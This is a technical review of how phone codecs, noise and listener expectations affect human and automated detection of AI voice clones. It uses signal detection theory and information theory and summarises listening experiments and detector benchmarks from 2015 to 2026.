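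Scores on this test rose quickly in 2026. In the release with 16 systems, Resemble AI led with 98.05%, and four systems exceeded 95%. Later in the year, Podonos listed 28 systems, 13 of them above 95%. Neural Defend led with 99.93%, or about three mistakes in the whole set. Selvarajan and colleagues, who work for Neural Defend, report that five entries from four companies had passed 99% in the release of 29 October 2026. The publicly available version of AASIST, trained on the 2019 competition data, scored 48%, no better than guessing.

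The near-perfect scores apply to good recordings. The genuine clips come from three public collections of people reading aloud, and Podonos discarded any synthetic clip that a speech recogniser could not transcribe correctly. A real call not only passes through a codec but also contains interruptions, background noise and unscripted speech.

Selvarajan and colleagues report that Podonos has also released two telephone versions of the same 4,524 clips. In the narrowband version, each clip goes through a 300–3,400 Hz filter and one of five codecs, including G.711, AMR and GSM full-rate. The wideband version uses a 50–7,000 Hz filter and either AMR-WB or EVS, each at two bitrates. Podonos does not disclose which codec each clip received. By 29 October 2026, it had published no telephone results to compare with the scores above 99%.

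All versions use the same clips and hidden labels, so a detector's scores can show how much worse it performs on the simulated phone line. Podonos also reports missed fakes and false alarms separately, which would show whether coding makes detectors miss more fakes or flag more genuine callers. But it scores each detector at its usual threshold, so a badly placed threshold alone could explain a drop. Since October 2026, companies have seen their results before deciding whether to publish them, so the worst telephone scores may go unpublished.

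## Why a channel helps weak fakes more than strong ones

Retraining cannot recover evidence that a phone line has destroyed, and information theory shows that this limits how well anyone can tell real from fake after a signal passes through a channel. A very good clone has little to gain from a poor line because there was hardly any evidence against it to destroy, but a mediocre clone may gain a lot. If so, full-fidelity tests understate the risk most for the systems that are least convincing in them.

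### Sensitivity and bias

The acceptance rate mixes sensitivity with response bias, and signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of how real it sounds, and that genuine clips make a stronger impression on average. The listener answers "real" whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the average impressions of genuine and fake clips, in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point midway between those averages. If H is the share of genuine items that people call real, and F is the share of fakes that they call real, then

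d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means people cannot tell the items apart. A negative c means they lean towards "real", and a positive c means they lean towards "fake".

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example with a sensitivity (d') of 2.0 and a bias (c) of −0.5. Applied to voice clips, those values describe a listener who would accept 93% of genuine clips and 31% of fakes. A listener with half the sensitivity and no bias would also accept 31% of fakes, but only 69% of genuine clips, so only the responses to genuine clips distinguish the two listeners.

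Overall accuracy has the same weakness. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) compares two people who have almost the same d' in a memory test, about 2.0. One has no bias and scores 84%, while the other says "yes" too readily and scores 74%.

Lavan and colleagues found an average d' of 1.30 for the generic AI voices described earlier and 0.10 for the clones. Listeners leaned towards "human" in both experiments, with c at −0.38 for the generic voices and −0.29 for the clones. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the same clones and human recordings to 172 people, who had a d' of 0.20 for the voices and 0.85 for AI-generated faces.

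The distinction also suggests another reading of the listening game run by Müller and Choong, who attribute the change since 2021 to growing distrust. Their pooled percentages correspond to a d' of about 1.2 in 2021 and 0.9 in 2026, while c rose from 0 to about 0.1. Players told real from fake less well, but a slight lean towards "fake" kept the acceptance rate almost level. The change of clips may explain part of this. A phone line could have both effects at once, and a study that reported only the acceptance rate would miss them.

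### What a channel can and cannot do

Let P be the distribution of genuine recordings and Q the distribution of fakes. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that any property of a recording can show:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A is any set of possible recordings. If 90% of genuine clips and 30% of fakes contained an audible breath, for instance, the distance would be at least 0.6. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they don't overlap.

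Someone who answers "real" for every recording in A, on a test with equal numbers of real and fake items, is right with probability (P(A) + 1 − Q(A))/2. With the best choice of A, this becomes

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV(P, Q))/2.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, use this formula to define how natural a restored image looks. It applies equally to sound.

Now send both kinds of recording through a channel K, which may filter them, compress them or add random noise. The data-processing inequality states that

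TV(K(P), K(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

A channel that processes real and fake recordings in the same way cannot move their distributions further apart. Anyone who has the clean file could put it through the same channel and then apply whatever rule works best on the received sound, so the clean file must allow at least as good a judgement. The best possible accuracy can therefore only fall or stay the same. It must fall if the channel is noisy and not of a degenerate kind, because such a channel brings the distributions strictly closer (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015, *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*). A plain filter can leave the distance unchanged, as it would if a fake's only flaw were its timing.

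The inequality also limits how much a channel can help each fake. If the best possible judge is right about a strong clone 58% of the time, a channel can lower that accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, because guessing is right 50% of the time. If the same judge is right about a weak clone 84% of the time, the channel could lower accuracy by up to 34 points.

This doesn't prove that the weak clone will gain more. Suppose its flaw is odd timing, which passes through any codec, while the strong clone's only flaw is a faint whistle at 10,000 Hz. A narrowband call would remove the whistle but leave the weak clone as detectable as before. Weak fakes gain more as a rule only if the channel shrinks the distances in roughly similar proportions.

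Some channels shrink the distance between real and fake by the same factor for every fake. If a cue is either present or absent, and a channel flips it at random with probability δ, the channel multiplies the distance by |1 − 2δ|, so flipping the cue a quarter of the time halves the distance. Polyanskiy and Wu discuss the general version of this factor, Dobrushin's coefficient, which is the largest fraction of any distance that a given channel can preserve.

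### An example with numbers

Most cues in a voice vary by degrees. Suppose that listeners judge by a single cue, which follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ in both real and fake speech, and that its averages differ by Δ. Then d' = Δ/σ. If the channel adds independent noise with standard deviation τ, sensitivity becomes

d' = Δ/√(σ² + τ²).

Noise with three times the cue's variance (τ² = 3σ²) therefore halves d', whatever the size of Δ. An unbiased listener's accuracy is Φ(d'/2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts standard deviations back into a proportion. The table compares a weak fake (d' = 2.0) with a strong one (d' = 0.4).

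| Fake | Condition | d' | Accuracy | Fakes judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Clean | 2.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Weak | Through the channel | 1.0 | 69% | 31% |
| Strong | Clean | 0.4 | 58% | 42% |
| Strong | Through the channel | 0.2 | 54% | 46% |

The gap in accuracy between the two systems narrows from 26 points to 15. The strong fake is still more convincing, but it had few flaws for the channel to hide, and its acceptance rate rises by only four points. The weak fake's acceptance rate nearly doubles. An evaluator who judged the weak system tolerable because it fooled one listener in six would find that it fools almost one in three over this channel.

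The pattern does not extend to the weakest fakes. If a channel halved d', listeners' accuracy on a crude robotic voice with a d' of 6 would fall from 99.9% to 93%, so they would still catch nearly all of these fakes. Halving d' lowers accuracy most, by about 16 points, when d' starts at roughly 2.7. A channel therefore helps mediocre systems most, where the flaws are audible but not glaring.

Existing generators differ enough for this to matter. Among the 138 systems in the listening game, players caught 61% of the fakes from commercial services and 86% of those from ASVspoof 5, a recent edition of the detection competition. Players accepted 64% of genuine clips, which implies a d' of about 0.65 for the commercial fakes and 1.4 for the ASVspoof 5 fakes. If a phone line halved both values, the gap in unbiased accuracy would shrink from 14 points to 8. Halving is only an assumption, and listening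 tests are needed to measure a codec's real effect.

### Where the argument stops

The inequality limits the best possible judge, but people fall well short of that limit. They overlook some evidence and misread other evidence, so a channel can improve their judgement by removing a misleading cue.

Suppose a listener takes crisp high frequencies as a sign of a real person, but one generator makes them slightly crisper than a microphone does. The listener adds this cue to a useful one, such as natural rhythm. Say the useful cue alone would give a d' of 1.0, the misleading cue alone would give −0.6, and the two vary independently. The listener's d' is then (1.0 − 0.6)/√2, or about 0.28. If a phone line removes the high frequencies and halves the useful cue, the listener's d' rises to 0.5. But the d' of an ideal judge, who would have read both cues correctly, drops from 1.17 to 0.5 because the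 line has removed information.

Listeners seem to follow unreliable cues. Müller and Choong cite work by Warren and colleagues in which preconceptions about accents and noise misled people. In the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, people who said they relied more on inflection called more voices real but were no more accurate. Those who said they relied more on breathing were slightly more accurate. That result is fragile, because breathing was one of eight attributes tested and Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths from these recordings before anyone heard them.

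People also don't use all the evidence they hear. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training led listeners' brains to respond to subtle acoustic differences between real and AI voices, but their answers didn't improve. A codec that removed those differences would make an ideal judge less accurate without affecting these listeners' accuracy.

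The inequality also requires real and fake speech to go through the same channel, meaning one that would process the same sound in the same way whoever produced it. A codec can meet this condition even if it distorts clones more than genuine voices. The condition fails when the route depends on who is calling. For example, a genuine executive talks into a mobile phone, while a fraudster may play a clone through a loudspeaker beside one. Even a perfect copy of the executive's voice could then sound different on arrival. This difference doesn't necessarily help the defender, since detectors missed more of the fakes that came through a loudspeaker in the role-played calls described earlier. Experiments that compress only the fakes, or only the genuine clips, also break the condition.

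A channel can also shift bias. Some compression may not affect sensitivity. *Acoustic compression in Zoom audio does not compromise voice recognition performance* found this for people recognising voices they had learned, which is a different task from spotting a fake. Bias could still shift if a bad line made every caller sound suspicious, or if listeners blamed the line for anything odd.

In the example above, suppose the channel halves the weak fake's d' to 1.0 and raises c from 0 to 0.5. People still accept 16% of the fakes, as in the clean test, so an evaluator who looked only at fakes would conclude that the channel had no effect. But the share of genuine callers whom people believe falls from 84% to 50%.

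For strong fakes, listeners' bias affects the acceptance rate far more than the loss of sensitivity does. At a d' of 0.2, moving c from −0.5 to 0.5 cuts the rate from 66% to 27%, whereas halving d' from 0.4 raised it by only four points. A full-fidelity test can therefore also give a badly wrong acceptance rate for an excellent clone if listeners are more trusting or more suspicious on the phone than in the experiment.

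Finally, a call usually lasts longer than a test clip. If each clip offered independent evidence, a listener who combined n clips perfectly would have a sensitivity of d'√n, so four times as much speech would make up for a channel that halved d'. At 5.4 seconds per clip, the average in the experiments by Barrington and colleagues, the listener's d' for the weak fake would return to its clean-audio value of 2.0 after about 22 seconds. Reaching the same level for the strong fake would take nine minutes. By this estimate, a poor line would protect a weak fake in a short voicemail but not for long in a conversation.

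*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for text. If the distance between human and machine writing is δ, the number of samples needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/δ², so here too, halving the distance quadruples that number. The proof assumes that the samples are independent and that the detector has exact models of both distributions. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) criticises that assumption for essays, and it is no more realistic for someone answering the phone, who has probably never knowingly heard a clone of the caller.

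The gain from extra seconds may be much smaller in practice. *MOZAIC* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI models to judge fake audio and video, compared three-second and six-second clips. Scores on one task were 5 to 8 points higher for the longer clips, but only because those clips included none from Wan2.2-Animate, a generator whose fakes the models almost never identified. Without that generator, the average gain was 0.1 points. The evidence for human listeners is also weak. When Barrington and colleagues analysed clip length and whether the speech was scripted together in their small follow-up, neither had a statistically significant effect. A second sentence from the same clone shares many of the first one's flaws and strengths, so it adds less evidence than a clip from a new speaker would.

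## What listening tests on degraded speech found

Halving d' was an assumption, but two published experiments measured the effect by playing people real and fake speech, both clean and degraded. The 2015 experiment simulated a phone line, and the 2021 one used restaurant noise, a mobile codec and a failing video call. In both, degraded audio made mediocre fakes harder to tell from real speech. Some channels also made people more willing to answer "human", but one made them much less willing, so degradation didn't always make fakes more believable.

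### A phone filter in 2015

In *Human vs Machine Spoofing Detection on Wideband and Narrowband Data*, Wester, Wu and Yamagishi (2015) compared how well people and automatic detectors identify fake speech. They used newspaper sentences read by British speakers, and fakes from 13 systems. Five were synthesisers, which turn text into speech, and eight were voice converters, which alter one person's recording to sound like someone else. All the clips had a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz. For the phone condition, the researchers reduced the rate to 8,000 Hz and applied the standard G.712 filter, which imitates the frequency response of telephone equipment. They added no codec, noise or lost packets.

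Separate groups of 30 native English speakers heard the two versions, in soundproof booths and over studio headphones. In the detection task, each person heard 130 clips of a few seconds, half of them fake, and decided whether a human or a machine was speaking. The instructions asked them to imagine an impostor trying to get into a bank account, and they heard five human and five artificial examples first. (The 16 kHz percentages for individual systems are all multiples of 1/135, which suggests that the results for this task come from 27 of the 30 listeners.)

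The filter made people worse at judging both kinds of clip, especially genuine ones. With it, they mistook 12.5% of fakes for human speech, up from 8.4%, and 19.6% of genuine clips for artificial speech, up from 12.5%.

In a separate task, the listeners compared each fake with a real recording of the person it imitated and judged whether the two sounded like the same speaker. The table shows both results for five of the systems.

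| System | Method | Judged human, 16 kHz | Judged human, phone filter | Accepted as the target, 16 kHz | Accepted as the target, phone filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-C1 | Tilts the spectrum of another person's recording | 27.4% | 40.7% | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| VC-GMM | Statistical conversion of another person's recording | 17.0% | 20.0% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| SS-SMALL-48 | Statistical synthesis, adapted to 48 kHz recordings | 3.0% | 14.0% | 28.7% | 34.8% |
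| SS-SMALL-16 | The same, adapted to 16 kHz recordings | 8.9% | 2.7% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| SS-MARY | Joins pieces of the target's own recordings | 8.1% | 6.0% | 74.5% | 68.1% |
| All 13 systems | | 8.4% | 12.5% | 32% | 31% |

VC-C1 sounded the most human and gained the most from the filter. This fits the prediction that channels help mediocre fakes most, because the best fake of 2015 was mediocre by present standards. Its percentages imply a d' of about 1.8 on clean audio, compared with 0.10 for the clones tested by Lavan and colleagues. But VC-C1 would have made a poor impersonator. It sounded human because it changed so little of the original recording, which also meant that it didn't sound like the target. Most listeners accepted SS-MARY as the target, but few thought it was human. A fraudster who imitates a particular person needs a voice that sounds both human and like that person.

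Three of the 13 systems became easier to detect through the filter. The change was about two points or less for SS-MARY and a converter called VC-EVC. Acceptances of SS-SMALL-16 fell further, from 12 in 135 trials to 4 in 150, but with 13 systems, one fall of that size could easily be due to chance.

The filter also changed the ranking of the systems. SS-SMALL-16 fooled more people than SS-SMALL-48 on clean audio and far fewer through the filter, though the two differ only in the sampling rate of the recordings used to adapt them. The two most human-sounding systems kept their ranks, but across all 13 the rank correlation between the clean and filtered results was only about 0.1. Part of this is statistical noise, since the other 11 systems all had clean acceptance rates between 3% and 9% and a few answers could reorder them. Still, the result gives no evidence that a leaderboard of similar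 voices would keep its order over the phone.

### Telling speakers apart

The same listeners also compared pairs of real recordings after hearing five sentences from the target speaker. According to the paper's text, they accepted an impostor as the target in 6.3% of trials at 16 kHz and 13.3% through the phone filter. They rejected the genuine speaker in 1.2% of trials at 16 kHz and 3.9% through the phone filter.

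These two error rates may be swapped, because the row labels in the paper's table contradict each other and a later article on the same 16 kHz experiment gives the reverse pattern. That article, *Anti-Spoofing for Text-Independent Speaker Verification* (Wu, De Leon and colleagues, 2016), includes more of the experiment's 100 listeners and reports that they accepted 2.4% of impostors and rejected 9.4% of genuine speakers. If the 2015 labels are wrong, the error that rose from 6.3% to 13.3% was the rejection of genuine speakers. Either way, sensitivity (d') fell from about 3.8 to 2.9, because swapping the error rates changes only the sign of c.

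On average, the filter did not help imperfect clones pass as their targets, even though it made real voices easier to confuse. Listeners accepted clones 32% of the time on clean audio and 31% through the filter. Acceptance fell for seven systems and rose for six. However, the researchers had told listeners that every test voice in this task was artificial and asked them to ignore its poor quality, so listeners judged resemblance without having to decide whether a voice was fake. The task could therefore miss any advantage a clone gains when a victim blames the phone line for a small difference in the voice.

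The filter reduced some differences between systems. Four closely related synthesisers had target acceptance rates between 29% and 39% on clean audio, and between 32% and 35% through the filter. On clean audio, the two adapted to 48 kHz recordings did worse than their 16 kHz counterparts with the same amount of training speech. Wu and colleagues found the same with the larger group and suspected that the buzzier sound of the 16 kHz versions made it harder to judge whether the speaker matched.

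### People, detectors and instructions

Wester and colleagues also ran an automatic detector on the same kinds of audio, and the phone filter affected its errors differently from listeners'. The detector's average error on fakes fell from 7.8% to 6.1% with the filter, while listeners' error rose. Most of the detector's improvement came from SS-MARY, which it missed 98% of the time at 16 kHz and 48% of the time through the filter. For one converter, VC-KPLS, listeners' error rose from 4.4% to 12.7%, but the detector still caught almost every clip. A detector's drop in accuracy over a phone line is therefore a poor guide to which fakes will fool more people there.

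The instructions given to listeners mattered more than the filter. In a pilot with 20 listeners, at 16 kHz and without the examples or the bank story, people judged 31.6% of the fakes human and called 10.6% of the genuine clips artificial. In the main experiment, people judged 8.4% of the fakes human, a difference from the pilot almost six times as large as the filter's effect. The pilot used different listeners and a different selection of clips, so the instructions may not explain all of the difference. The researchers suspected that some pilot listeners had heard the faults in a fake but attributed them to a distorted recording of a human, and a person on a bad phone line has even more reason to do so.

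### Noise, a mobile codec and a failing video call

Terblanche, Harrison and Gully used better fakes and harsher channels in *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech* (2021). They chose three neural synthesisers from the 2019 ASVspoof competition to cover the range of quality that listeners had reported in an earlier test. A08 was the weakest, A07 was in the middle, and A10, which builds on the Tacotron 2 synthesiser, was the best.

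Each voice appeared in four conditions: clean audio at 16,000 samples a second, audio with crowded-restaurant noise, a mobile call and a video call. For the mobile call, the researchers imitated a poor GSM connection by using the AMR codec at its lowest rate, 4.75 kbit/s. For the video call, they played the clips over Zoom while a program dropped each incoming frame with 85% probability, then selected passages with obvious damage. The video-call condition is far worse than the channels in most detector research. Shi and colleagues, for instance, stopped at 20% packet loss.

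The researchers analysed 165 people's answers to an online test. Each person heard 32 clips, two for every combination of voice quality and channel, and rated them from 1 (definitely synthesised) to 7 (definitely human). The researchers converted the ratings into "human" or "not human" and discarded 161 answers at the midpoint. As in 2015, participants played someone guarding a bank against fake voices. They knew whether each clip was supposed to come from the internet, a phone or a noisy restaurant, and could replay it as often as they liked.

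| Condition | A08 and A07 judged human | A10 judged human | Genuine speech judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | About 20% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Restaurant noise | About 45% | 88% | About 90% |
| GSM at 4.75 kbit/s | About 45% | The highest of the four voices | Lower than A10, with wide variation |
| Failing video call | Below 50% | Below 50%, but above genuine speech | Below 50% |

In noise and over GSM, the two weaker synthesisers fooled people more than twice as often as on clean audio, so a test using only clean audio would have badly underestimated them. This was not true of A10, because people already judged it human on clean audio about as often as they did the real recordings.

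Over GSM, people judged A10 human more often than the genuine speech. If that held in general, a real caller on a poor mobile line would be less believable than a good fake. But listeners disagreed widely about the genuine speech in this condition. They also apparently all heard the same two recordings, one of a man and one of a woman, so one odd recording could have a large influence even with 165 listeners.

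The failing video call made every voice less believable, including the real ones. Terblanche and colleagues suggest that listeners on the lookout for synthetic speech expected it to sound like the glitches. Belief in A10, the best fake, dropped from about 80% to below 50%, so a clean test would have overstated how often it was believed over such a call. A clean test also would not have shown that most answers to genuine speakers on the call were "not human".

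Oddly, people gave the most correct answers on the video call. Three quarters of the clips were fake, so a listener who called every clip fake would have scored 75%. The study's overall accuracy of 56% also depends on the mix of clips, because it combines fairly good detection of the weaker synthesisers with very poor detection of A10.

Accuracy also varied with the listener's equipment. The 45% of participants who wore headphones were better at identifying the two weaker synthesisers than those who used loudspeakers, as one would expect if loudspeakers and the room hide some flaws. With A10, the loudspeaker users did better, and the researchers could not explain why. Participants chose their own equipment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

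### Sensitivity or bias

Neither paper reports d' or c, but the usual formulas give approximate values wherever the text has percentages for both genuine and fake speech, which it doesn't for GSM or the video call. For the 2021 test, the estimates also use rounded figures for the typical listener rather than exact counts.

| Test | Condition | Genuine judged human | Fakes judged human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
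| 2015, all 13 systems | 16 kHz | 87.5% | 8.4% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 2015, all 13 systems | Phone filter | 80.4% | 12.5% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 2021, A08 and A07 | Clean | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 2021, A08 and A07 | Restaurant noise | 90% | 45% | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2021, A10 | Clean | 80% | 80% | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| 2021, A10 | Restaurant noise | 90% | 88% | 0.1 | −1.2 |

(The values of c for A10 are not comparable with those for the weaker systems, because c measures the distance from a midpoint that depends on the fake.)

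The 2015 filter reduced sensitivity by about a fifth and left bias (c) nearly unchanged, which is the pattern to expect from a channel that only removes evidence. If c had stayed exactly the same, the loss of sensitivity would have raised acceptance of the fakes from 8.4% to about 13%, slightly more than the researchers observed.

Restaurant noise, by contrast, raised acceptance of the weaker fakes from 20% to 45% mainly by making people answer "human" more often, whatever they heard. The drop in d' from 1.7 to 1.4 would alone have raised acceptance to about 24%, while the shift in bias alone would have raised it to about 40%. The same shift explains why acceptance of genuine speech also went up, and why A10 gained in noise even though listeners already couldn't distinguish it from genuine speech.

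The estimate of bias (c) is more reliable than the estimate of sensitivity (d'). If each of the rounded percentages for restaurant noise were wrong by a few points, the fall in d' could disappear or double, but c would stay between about −0.4 and −0.7.

A change in c has two possible causes, and these data cannot separate them. People may have become more lenient, for example because they blamed the restaurant noise for anything odd. Or the noise may have made every clip sound more human, by covering small faults in the real recordings too or by suggesting that the speaker was in a real place. Participants in the Barrington experiments often named background noise as a clue, although it did not make them more accurate. The distinction matters for fraud because warning bank staff about noisy calls might remove leniency, but would probably not stop the noise from making voices sound more human.

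For GSM, the text supports only a limit on sensitivity (d'). Listeners judged the weaker fakes human about as often as in restaurant noise but rated genuine speech as less natural. If they still judged 80% of genuine speech human, as on clean audio, d' would be about 1.0, and at 60% it would be about 0.4. Sensitivity therefore probably fell further over the mobile codec than in restaurant noise. That would agree with the detector studies, in which coding harmed detection more than narrow bandwidth did, but the 2021 test can't confirm this because it had no condition that filtered the speech without a codec.

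### Recent voice clones

Both tests used fakes that are now old. No published listening test appears to have played voice clones from 2025 or 2026 over a phone codec. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) reviews the main studies of human listeners and describes none that varied a phone channel. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) lists only 12 papers that measure how well people distinguish real from fake audio.

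*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of four phone scams, including a bank fraud and a tax fraud. Two AI voices from Play.ht and two American men each delivered them in calm and urgent versions, with the same "uh" and "um" written into the scripts. The 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly. Bhatti and colleagues report a d' near zero, but an accuracy that far below chance implies a negative value, about −0.6 for an unbiased listener. People tended to take the AI voices for human and the humans for AI. Reading scripted hesitations, as Design Arena's human readers also did, may have made the men sound artificial. The experiment used too few voices to show much about AI speech in general. It also didn't test the effect of phone lines, because the researchers did nothing to the finished AI clips except equalise their loudness.

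*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested current voice-cloning systems on recordings of meetings, which are much messier than read speech. Listeners heard a real clip and a clone and chose the one they thought was real, so a perfect clone would be chosen half the time. They chose clones from Qwen3-TTS, the strongest system, in 27% or 36% of rounds, depending on how the researchers ran it, and clones from the other systems in at most 9%. Listeners noticed that the clones reproduced the voice but not the sounds around it. A fraudster could add such sounds by playing the clone through a loudspeaker in a noisy room, and a phone's noise suppression might remove them from genuine calls, so this gap could be much smaller on the phone. The study also included air-traffic radio, which resembles a poor phone line more than a meeting does, but Google's Gemini, an AI model, judged those clips in place of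 human listeners.

*RVCBench* (2026) compressed recent voice clones with MP3, AAC and Opus and simulated a narrowband phone line, then used automatic measures to check how much of the speech and the target speaker's voice survived. Those measures don't show whether a person would believe the clone, or how a genuine recording would fare on the same line.

The test with the most suitable design is a public quiz at Lancaster University. According to Bot or Not?'s *Speech editions* (2026), it uses 201 AI recordings that vary across three levels each of voice quality and line quality (phone, internet and studio), with about 22 recordings in each combination. One stated aim is to find out whether a poor line masks the faults of synthetic speech. By July 2026, the project had 1,681 responses and a mean score of 69.8%, but it had not published results by line quality. Its speech comes from the 2019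 ASVspoof collection, as in the 2021 experiment, so any findings would concern old synthesisers. Bot or Not? describes varying the line only for the AI recordings. Unless the 200 human recordings vary in the same way, listeners could learn to associate a phone line with AI, and the quiz could not separate how well they detect AI on each line from how readily they answer "AI".

Without such a test, the acceptance rate of a current clone over the phone could be almost anything. The table below starts from the clones in the Barrington experiment (d' of about 0.7) and shows how the rate would change if a channel altered sensitivity or bias by as much as the older experiments suggest. For the video call, it assumes that the acceptance rate of genuine speech fell from 80% to 50%, the smallest fall consistent with the published result, while sensitivity stayed the same.

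| Assumed effect of the channel | Clones judged real | Genuine speech judged real |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean audio, as measured) | 39% | 67% |
| The loss of sensitivity from the 2015 phone filter | 42% | 65% |
| The change in sensitivity and bias from restaurant noise | 64% | 83% |
| The shift in bias from the failing video call | 13% | 35% |

These figures are only illustrative. The loss of sensitivity that mattered in 2015 hardly changes the result for a current clone, while the shifts in bias move it by about 25 points in either direction. But bias is the part of the older results least likely to carry over. People in both experiments knew that fakes were present, and in 2021 they also knew which channel they were hearing. Players of the listening game run by Müller and Choong also leaned slightly more towards answering "fake" in 2026 than in 2021, so people may now be less inclined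 to assume that a noisy recording is real.

Hearing a stranger's voice for a few seconds also differs from getting a call that seems to come from a relative. *The grandparent scam*, a small study by Schedel and de Jong-Lendle (2025 conference abstracts of IAFPA, the forensic phonetics association), compared 15 people who knew the speakers with 15 who did not. Those who knew the speakers did better with natural speech and with clones from ElevenLabs and Speechify. Among relatives, siblings had a recognition rate of 74%, parents 71% and grandparents 56%, although only seven grandparents took part. A phone line would reduce familiar listeners' accuracy more if they rely on fine details of the voice than if they rely on the speaker's rhythm and choice of words, which a codec preserves.

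## What listeners notice when nobody has warned them

Nearly all the listening tests described so far told people to expect fakes. Before the real-or-fake experiment by Barrington and colleagues, for instance, listeners heard two genuine voices and two AI-generated ones as examples. A warning makes people listen to how a voice sounds as well as to what it says. It also changes bias (c), because someone who expects fakes has a reason to answer "fake" whenever a clip sounds slightly odd. People who answer a fraudulent call usually have no warning, so a test that gives one may understate the risk even if it reproduces the phone line perfectly.

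### A cloned voice in a quiz

In *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024) told 31 people in the Czech Republic that they were testing the usability of voice messages. A narrator sent each person five recorded messages over WhatsApp as part of a game. Each message gave three statements about a country, and the player replied with the false one. The researchers did not tell players that one of the five messages used a clone of the narrator's voice, but the instructions asked them to report anything out of the ordinary.

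The finished clone was mediocre, with an average rating of 3.0 out of 5 from twelve people who regularly work with deepfakes. The researchers made it with YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, by converting a woman's recording into the narrator's voice. They then removed noise, cut out some audible faults and adjusted the pitch.

Nobody reacted to the fake message during the game, though one player asked for it again before answering the question. When a questionnaire afterwards asked whether anything had seemed unusual, one person in 31 (3.2%) mentioned a sign of a fake. Thirteen mentioned poor audio, but it's unclear from the paper whether they all meant the fake message or the recordings in general. About a third of the players said they had concentrated on the facts, hadn't thought of fraud and had considered lower quality normal.

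The players then learned from the questionnaire that at least one message was fake and had to say which. This time 26 of the 31 players (84%) picked only the cloned message, and four more picked it along with a genuine one. Malinka and colleagues compare this to a well-known demonstration in which people counting basketball passes overlook someone in a gorilla suit.

However, some players may have noticed that the fake came through a loudspeaker, rather than that the voice was cloned. The narrator spoke the genuine messages directly. In a trial run, the loudspeaker caused an obvious difference in background noise, so the researchers added brown noise, a low rumble, to all five messages. Even so, 55% of players said they had picked the fake because it differed from the others, and only 23% named typical faults of synthetic speech. To test whether the loudspeaker gave the fake away, the researchers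 would have needed a control group that heard the narrator's real voice through it. And because every message included the rumble, the experiment cannot show whether the rumble made the fake harder to detect.

A newer clone would probably have been harder to find even after the reveal. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners identified 84% of fully synthetic Czech sentences from YourTTS but only 63% of those from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs. They also mistook about a third of the genuine Czech sentences for synthetic speech.

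### Comparing warned and unwarned listeners

Malinka and colleagues also ran a test with a warning, in which they gave 85 other people up to 14 pairs of clips and asked which clip in each pair was fake. In each pair, the same speaker said the same words, once in a genuine recording and once in a YourTTS clone. Accuracy ranged from 67% among people who had never heard of deepfakes to 94% among men. The warning may not account for the whole gap between these figures and the 3.2%, because almost everything else about the two tests differed too.

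| | Game, before the reveal | Game, after the reveal | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 31 | The same 31 | 85 others |
| Fakes | One clone, cleaned up | The same clone | Many clones, deliberately left noisy |
| Question | Did anything seem unusual? | Which of the five messages is fake? | Which of these two clips is fake? |
| Correct by guessing | Close to 0% | 20% for a single pick | 50% |
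| Correct | 3% | 84% | 67% to 94%, depending on the group |

The paired format alone makes the task easier, because the listener has a genuine version of the same sentence for comparison. In signal detection theory, the expected accuracy in such a test is

P(correct) = Φ(d'/√2).

Listeners picked the fake in about 87% of pairs on average, which implies a sensitivity (d') of about 1.6. Unbiased listeners with that sensitivity would have been right about 79% of the time if they had heard one clip at a time.

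The comparison within the game is better controlled, since the listeners and recordings stayed the same. But the question changed from open-ended to a choice among five, and players could listen again. The sample was also small. With one success in 31, the true rate of unprompted detection could be as high as 17%. The players came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and 42% worked in IT. They may have trusted the narrator more than strangers would, but also known more about fakes than most people.

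In the paired test, people with headphones found 91.5% of the fakes and those with loudspeakers found 81.4%, although listeners had chosen their own equipment. Clone quality mattered less. The researchers automatically scored each clone for sound quality and resemblance to the speaker, and accuracy fell only from 88% for the lowest-scoring group to 85% for the highest-scoring.

### Changes that people miss

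People can also miss a change from one human voice to another. *When less is heard than meets the ear* (Fenn, Shintel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on real phone calls in which one woman asked three questions and another then took over without saying so. *Change deafness* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that one person in 16 noticed in one version of the experiment and one in 24 in another, even when a supervisor later asked whether the voice had changed. When the researchers warned people that the voice might change, 75% noticed. Eleven of 12 unwarned people noticed when a man replaced the woman.

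These callers were different people, whose voices differed more than a good clone differs from its target. Listeners did remember something of the voices, since 74% could later tell an interviewer's voice from a stranger's. Fenn and colleagues conclude that people don't continuously monitor the fine detail of a voice during a natural conversation. Their listeners had never met the interviewer, though, so someone called by a supposed relative has more to compare the voice with.

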